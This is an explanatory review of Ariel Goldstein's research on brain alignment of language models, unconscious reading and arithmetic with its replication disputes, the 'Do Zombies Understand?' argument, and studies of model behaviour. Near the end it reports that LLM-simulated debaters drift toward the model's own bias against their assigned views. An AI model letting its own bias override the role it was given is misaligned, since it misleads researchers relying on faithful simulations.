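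Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) developed this argument in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*. A language model's next-word predictions improve up to its last layer, but its match with the brain peaks 40 to 70 percent of the way through. Goldstein's layer study found the same pattern, with the best average fit in the IFG at layer 22 of 48. Cheng and her co-authors measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which its embeddings vary. Intrinsic dimension tends to peak where a model represents the most abstract features of a text. On the podcast recordings, it correlated at 0.83 with a layer's fit to the brain across six language models. If prediction explained the fit, it should have correlated at close to −1 with a layer's average surprisal, a measure of error in predicting the next word, but the correlation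 was −0.31. Training models directly to predict brain activity also increased their intrinsic dimension.

The link seems to extend to speaking. In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026) analysed recordings of seven Japanese speakers conversing in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The models' middle layers matched brain activity best during both speaking and listening, and intrinsic dimension again correlated closely with how well a layer matched.

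These results seriously weaken the argument that a good match shows the brain predicts the next word, but they are less of a problem for the idea that brains and models learn similar representations. Cheng and her co-authors suggest that next-word prediction is hard enough to force a model to learn abstract features, and other tasks might do the same. In the geometry paper, Goldstein similarly proposes that the representations of people and models should converge if both learn the structure of language from how others use it. Researchers still dispute whether brains and models also reach those representations by similar steps.

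The layer study is Goldstein's best evidence that brains and language models process words in similar steps. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for a related pattern in fMRI scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Embeddings predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages, though average correlations within large brain networks stayed below 0.04. The researchers found no consistent progression from early layers matching sensory regions to late layers matching higher ones. Static embeddings predicted activity as well as, or slightly better than, contextual embeddings from BERT, a model that uses the words on both sides of a gap. The researchers conclude that the match between brain and model mostly reflects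 information about word meaning that persists across layers.

This weakens the claim that a model's layers line up with a hierarchy of brain regions, but it has little bearing on Goldstein's timing result, which concerns successive moments within a single region. The scanner took one image every two seconds, while the whole sequence in the temporal pole lasts about half a second, and Yang and her co-authors accept that faster recordings may show a hierarchy that theirs cannot. BERT also received only the current sentence, about 15 words, which limited how much context could help. The results don't favour the abstraction account either, since intrinsic dimension did not track the match in these data.

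Even so, an early-to-late order is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Any system that gradually works out a word's meaning in context would probably form simpler representations first and richer ones later. A traditional linguistic theory, in which the listener identifies sounds, then word parts, then grammar, then meaning, also implies a sequence.

### Do rules and symbols still have a place?

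Goldstein and colleagues tested a version of that traditional sequence in the layer study. They described every word in the podcast in four ways:

- **Phonemes:** 33 yes-or-no features for each speech sound, such as whether it is voiced, for up to 17 sounds per word.
- **Morphemes:** which of the story's 1,042 meaningful word parts the word contains, and in what order.
- **Syntax:** the grammatical category of the word, of the word it depends on, and of its leftmost and rightmost dependants.
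- **Semantics:** 96 numbers from spaCy, a standard language-processing program.

They reduced each description to 50 numbers and ran the same regressions. All four predicted brain activity to some degree, but less well than the language models did, and their peaks did not follow the expected order.

This result does not discredit linguistics. With only four levels to compare, rather than 48 layers, even a correlation of 0.9 between level and lag would miss the usual two-sided threshold for significance. The semantic numbers come from a trained neural network, so they are hardly symbolic. Reducing more than 6,000 morpheme features to 50 probably discards most of what distinguishes rare words. The syntax features label a word's grammatical neighbours but don't describe the steps by which a listener would build the sentence, which are the most important part of rule-based theories. The authors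 acknowledge that many other implementations are possible and that some might even beat language models, and they say others should use the public data to try.

The other two studies reached similar results with different features. In the geometry study, 75 features covering parts of speech, spelling patterns, prefixes and suffixes predicted brain responses to new words better than chance but significantly less well than GPT-2. In the conversation study, symbolic features explained very little brain activity that Whisper's embeddings did not. But a simple classifier could recover symbolic categories from Whisper itself. It identified phonemes from the speech embeddings with about 54 percent accuracy (chance was 4 percent) and parts of speech from the language embeddings with about 67 percent accuracy (chance was 20 percent). Goldstein's team takes this to mean that such categories emerge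 from statistical learning and need not be built in. A linguist could reply that the embeddings predict brain activity so well partly because they contain categories linguists had already described.

The best case for the rule-based view is sentence structure. "Harry throws the broom" and "The broom throws Harry" contain the same words, and readers can tell who did what to whom only from their order. Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, used this example to explain an experiment with fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They scrambled the order of the words they gave to versions of GPT-2. The models' match with the brain recordings fell but remained strong in language regions, so much of the match does not require sentence structure.

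Merlin and Toneva then compared ordinary models with versions further trained on the book, chosen so that scrambling the word order worsened next-word prediction equally in both. Some of the match between models and brain activity in the IFG and the angular gyrus, a language-related region further back, still depended on word order. Merlin and Toneva suspect that it reflects meaning that arises from combinations of words. If they are right, language models capture some of this meaning, but that does not show that they combine words as people do. In the layer paper, Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that language models have trouble with complex sentences, and they propose reconciling the two traditions.

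### The differences Goldstein accepts

The largest difference is that GPT-2 can process many words in parallel, passing each through successive layers, whereas the brain seems to take words one at a time and go through a comparable sequence of steps over time within a single area. Goldstein and colleagues therefore suspect that the brain works more like a recurrent network, which runs the same circuit repeatedly and feeds each result into the next step. They suggest that a stack of such networks might fit the brain better than GPT-2 does, but leave testing this to future studies.

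Brains and models also learn from very different material. A person would need hundreds or thousands of years to hear the text used to train a language model. Children learn language from far less, and they learn it from speech while seeing, touching and interacting with other people. Schain and Goldstein want to build models whose architecture, training and data are closer to human ones. Such models would also help with the dispute over mechanism, because researchers could change one of the three at a time and see whether the match with the brain improves.

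## Consciousness, machine understanding and the behaviour of language models

In his doctoral research, Goldstein tried to work out what consciousness does by elimination. If people can do something without awareness, he reasoned, consciousness is not necessary for it, and its function must lie elsewhere. He wrote on his page at the Hassin Lab that he took this indirect approach because the question itself had proved hard to research.

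### Reading and arithmetic without awareness

In *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) set out to show that people can unconsciously combine several hidden words or numbers by rules. Most psychologists at the time thought this required consciousness, though they accepted that people can process a single hidden word or number unconsciously. Goldstein, one of the six authors, helped design and run the experiments and analyse the data.

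The method, continuous flash suppression, presents a phrase or an equation to one eye and patterns that change ten times a second to the other. The patterns can keep the person from seeing the phrase or equation for a couple of seconds, far longer than older masking techniques allow. The team tested 372 students in 13 experiments, including controls in which nothing hid the words.

For reading, the researchers timed how long a hidden phrase took to reach awareness. Participants pressed a key as soon as they saw any part of it. Nonsensical Hebrew sentences such as "I ironed coffee" took 939 milliseconds on average, and sensible ones took 959. With a second set of sentences, such as "the bench ate a zebra", the gap was 49 milliseconds. Two-word phrases with unpleasant meanings, such as "black eye", also reached awareness sooner, although the separate words were neutral. When the phrases were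 in plain view, people located all kinds equally fast, so quicker key-pressing probably doesn't explain the results. However, the researchers acknowledge a simpler explanation for the sentence results. "Ironed" and "coffee" rarely go together, and the brain may register that without working out what the sentence means.

For arithmetic, they hid an equation such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" for about two seconds, then showed a number for participants to read aloud. Participants were about 15 milliseconds faster when the number was the correct answer, which suggested that they had solved the equation. A second experiment with shorter exposures gave a similar result.

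Both experiments found an effect only for subtraction, which is awkward because addition is easier. The team found an effect for addition only after switching to shorter equations and a new task, in which people judged whether a visible sum was correct. People then made errors on 3.2 percent of trials when the hidden equation had the same result as the visible one, and on 4.4 percent when it did not. The addition result is less convincing than it would have been if it had appeared at the first attempt.

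Hassin argued more broadly that unconscious processes can perform every basic function that conscious ones can. *Definitely maybe*, a 2015 critique of this thesis, describes reading and effortful arithmetic as a particularly strong test of it. Goldstein and Hassin published a commentary on the critique in 2017. By then, other laboratories were having trouble reproducing the 2012 results.

### Replications and reanalyses

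Later work has challenged the reading results most strongly. Rabagliati and colleagues (2018), in *The importance of awareness for understanding language*, ran ten high-powered studies and found no evidence that people can understand a phrase or even a single word without awareness. People did unconsciously register simpler features, such as the length of a sentence and whether its alphabet was familiar, so the method could detect some kinds of unconscious processing. The team's simulations suggest that the earlier results may have been false positives. The times at which hidden phrases reach awareness have a long tail of slow responses, and common rules for excluding data produce too many false positives when times are distributed this way.

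The idea that odd things break through sooner also had a weak basis. Sklar and colleagues took it partly from a 2011 finding about objects that don't belong in a scene. Tal and Mudrik (2024) note that larger studies failed to reproduce that finding. Liad Mudrik co-wrote both the original study and one of the failed replications.

Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017) recounts the more complicated history of the arithmetic results. Andrew Karpinski's team at Temple University first reported unconscious addition but not subtraction, the reverse of the 2012 result. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann asked for the data and found a calculation error. When Karpinski corrected it, the addition effect disappeared, and he retracted the paper. Moors and Hesselmann also reanalysed the 2012 data and found the evidence much weaker than they had expected. Hassin, who had shared that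 data, said he was ready to adjust his conclusions as more results came in.

Karpinski, Briggs and Yale (2019) then published a new version, *A direct replication*, that reported weak evidence for unconscious subtraction after all. Both versions had 94 participants, so they probably used the same data. If so, the effect depends on how the data are analysed, which makes it a poor basis for such a large claim.

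### Were the participants really unaware?

After the first arithmetic experiment, participants took an awareness test in which they looked at hidden equations again and guessed whether the first digit was odd or even. Guessing alone would give 50 percent, but the 42 participants averaged 65 percent, so many of them had seen something. The team excluded 21 people who scored reliably above chance and four who reported seeing the equations, then analysed the other 17.

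Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, objected that selecting people for their low awareness scores is misleading because of regression to the mean. A test score reflects both what a person can see and luck. People with the lowest scores have usually had bad luck and would tend to do better on a second test, so the selected group is likely to be more aware than its scores suggest.

Shanks built a model without any unconscious arithmetic to see whether it could produce the same pattern. Each simulated person has a single internal representation of the equation, with strength S, which affects both measures:

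priming (milliseconds) = 18 × S + noise

awareness (score above chance) = 0.12 × S + noise

"Priming" here means the gain in speed when the number is the right answer. If S is zero, both measures average zero, so the model has no priming without awareness. Yet the simulated people who were classified as unaware still showed 10.9 milliseconds of priming. That figure is probably too high, because priming averages 18 milliseconds in the model but averaged only 10.8 across all 42 real participants.

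Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, replied that Shanks had overestimated the problem. They argued that their awareness test was reliable, and that the distortion is not a major concern when awareness and priming are uncorrelated. They also rejected a check that Shanks had proposed, which predicts the unaware group's priming from the correlation r between awareness and priming:

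predicted priming = r × awareness

Both quantities are measured in standard deviations from the average of all participants. For the 2012 data, the prediction is 0.198 × (−0.785) = −0.155, or about 7 milliseconds of priming. The observed priming was 15 milliseconds, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.9 to 23.4, so the prediction fell just inside the interval.

Sklar and his co-authors were right that this check can miss real effects. If everyone solved the equations unconsciously, however much they saw, awareness and priming would be uncorrelated, and the predicted priming would equal the average for all participants. The unaware group would show that amount, so the check would detect nothing unusual.

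Rothkirch, Shanks and Hesselmann (2022), in *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, answered that the 2021 reply had misunderstood the bias. Selecting people with low awareness scores does not inflate their measured priming. It makes them look less aware than they are, and the size of this error depends on the reliability of the awareness test, which runs from 0 to 1:

true awareness of subgroup = group mean − reliability × (group mean − subgroup mean)

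The reliability of the 2012 awareness tests was between 0.7 and 0.9. With a group mean of 65 percent and a subgroup mean of 50 percent, the subgroup's true awareness is estimated at between 51.5 and 54.5 percent. If priming rises in proportion to awareness, as it does in Shanks's model, this would produce only one to three milliseconds of priming. This rough calculation favours Goldstein's side, because regression to the mean is probably too small to explain the 15 milliseconds of priming.

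But Rothkirch and his co-authors also have a simpler objection, which doesn't depend on any correction. In the second arithmetic experiment, the participants the team had kept as unaware scored 52 percent on the awareness test, reliably above chance. Shanks recommends hiding the equations well enough that nobody needs to be excluded, for example by showing them more briefly.

In *Progressing, not regressing*, Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues propose a possible statistical solution, while *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* extends the objection to other ways of inferring unconscious perception. Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) report that results in the field often contradict each other. Unconscious arithmetic remains possible, but the 2012 experiments do not establish it, and the evidence that people can read whole phrases unconsciously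 is even weaker.

### A chatbot that passes every test

The 2012 paper examined whether people can do intellectual work without awareness. Goldstein and his Hebrew University colleague Gabriel Stanovsky ask in *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) whether a machine that does all such work without awareness would understand any of it.

They imagine a chatbot called Z that runs on ordinary hardware and only performs mathematical operations on its input. Anyone can inspect its code, training data and weights. Z excels on every language test that people have devised or ever will, seemingly without subjective experience. It is the chatbot version of a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human but has no inner experience.

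Does Z understand? Goldstein and Stanovsky offer two definitions, one for each answer:

- **Functional understanding:** a model understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert.
- **Conscious understanding:** a model understands a task if it meets the functional definition and also has subjective experience.

Without endorsing either side, they claim that people who argue about whether language models understand often disagree because they define understanding differently, and that the difference is about consciousness.

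In support of the functional definition, they cite how AI researchers have measured progress. Chess was a test of machine intelligence for decades, until computers beat the best players and researchers moved on to Go. Similarly, fewer researchers built models for SNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, once scores levelled off. As of late 2026, the best models meet the functional definition on many tasks in mathematics, programming and other fields but fall short of experts on other tasks, so none of them is Z.

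For the conscious definition, Goldstein and Stanovsky cite the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote sonnets because of emotions it felt. They also cite John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and he later wrote that the argument concerned consciousness or intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about things).

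The Chinese room also exposes a flaw in the conscious definition. The man in the room is conscious, and with his rulebook he performs as well as a Chinese speaker. He therefore meets both conditions, although Searle argues that he does not understand Chinese. The definition would need to require an experience of understanding the task, not just any experience.

Goldstein and Stanovsky say that the question of consciousness lies behind all discussion of whether language models understand, but some of their other evidence for this is thin. One example is a passage by Emily Bender and co-authors, well-known critics of claims that language models understand. The passage is about beliefs, intentions and common ground between speakers, and does not mention experience. A critic could deny that a chatbot has intentions without taking a view on whether it is conscious.

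### Does it matter how the chatbot works?

Goldstein and Stanovsky reply to three objections. One is that understanding depends on how a system works inside, not on experience. On this view, Z would understand if it reached an answer by reasoning, but not if it looked the answer up in a huge table or relied on superficial patterns in its training data.

They reply that Z could not work in either of those inferior ways. A superficial pattern by definition fails on some examples, and Z never fails where people succeed. A table on physical hardware holds finitely many entries, but human language allows infinitely many meaningful texts, so the table would fail on some of them.

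The argument from infinity is weaker than it looks, because a human expert can also read only a finite number of texts in a lifetime, and a large enough table could match the expert on all of them. The table's size is a better reason to rule it out. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody could build the table, even if only a tiny fraction of those sequences made sense.

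But design may still matter. If perfect performance matters because it rules out lookup tables and superficial patterns, then it is evidence of the right inner workings, and understanding may consist of those workings. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Machine understanding* with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up past measurements and gets 83 percent of a test right. The other uses the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76 percent. Someone who equates understanding with the test score must prefer the table, but someone who cares about inner workings can prefer the formula because it represents how distance depends on time.

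New examples would expose the table's limits, so the two views might agree about a system that passes every possible test. No real system has done that. People can only give a model a finite number of tests, and two models with the same score may work very differently.

Another problem is that Z differs from a human in more than consciousness. Goldstein and Stanovsky write that only consciousness distinguishes zombies from humans. That is true of the philosophical zombie, which has a human body and brain, but Z is a computer program. Its internal structure, or the fact that it has never had contact with the things its words refer to, could be a reason to deny that it understands. Chen and her co-authors treat accounts of understanding based on structure and on contact with the world as separate, alongside those based on ability and experience. The zombie argument is useful for people whose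 disagreement is about consciousness, but its two definitions leave out much of the debate.

According to another objection, Z is impossible because nothing could perform so well without being conscious. Goldstein and Stanovsky answer that this is compatible with the view that understanding requires consciousness, and only adds that the performance requires it too. That is fair, but it changes the disagreement. If only conscious systems could pass every test, both definitions would apply to the same systems at that level of performance. The remaining question would be what consciousness makes possible, which is a factual question and the one Goldstein addressed in his doctorate. Evidence that people need awareness to understand a sentence would give the objection some support, though a machine might not need awareness to do the same.

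The last objection is that nobody can answer the question without first defining understanding. Goldstein and Stanovsky accept that different definitions give different answers, and say the question is meant to reveal which definition a person holds. They suggest similarly asking whether a zombie could be empathetic.

The paper does not discuss the risks or regulation of AI. In November 2024, Goldstein gave a webinar with Mariya Toneva and Jean-Rémi King on using language models to study how the brain processes language, and its abstract does not discuss these topics either (World Wide, 2024).

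### Riddles, debates and confidence

Goldstein has also studied how language models behave, without asking whether they are conscious. In 2023, he and his co-authors tested models up to GPT-4 on "stumpers", short riddles that most people find hard because they picture the situation wrongly, but whose answers are easy to check. The newer models solved more riddles than people did, but people were better at judging whether a proposed answer was right. Under the functional definition, a model could understand how to solve a riddle without understanding how to check the solution. Much stronger models have since replaced those in the study, so its results don't show how current models compare with people.

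In a 2024 study of simulated political debates, language models played people with opposing views. The simulated debaters tended to drift towards the model's own bias, even when it conflicted with their assigned views. When the researchers changed the bias through further training, the debaters shifted with it. This is a warning for social scientists who hope to use language models in place of human participants, because a change of opinion in such a debate may come from the model rather than the arguments.

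In 2025, Goldstein and colleagues at Google modified a common method for improving a language model's answers, in which the model solves a problem several times and the most frequent answer is chosen. They had the model rate its confidence in each attempt and gave confident attempts more weight. In an invented example, three attempts give the answer 12 with a confidence of 0.3 each, and two give 15 with a confidence of 0.8 each. A simple vote chooses 12, but the weighted vote chooses 15, because the totals are 0.9 for 12 and 1.6 for 15. On average, the weighted method needed over 40 percent fewer attempts to match the simple vote. The models' confidence ratings therefore helped identify the right answers, though a system can usefully measure its own reliability without any experience of being sure.
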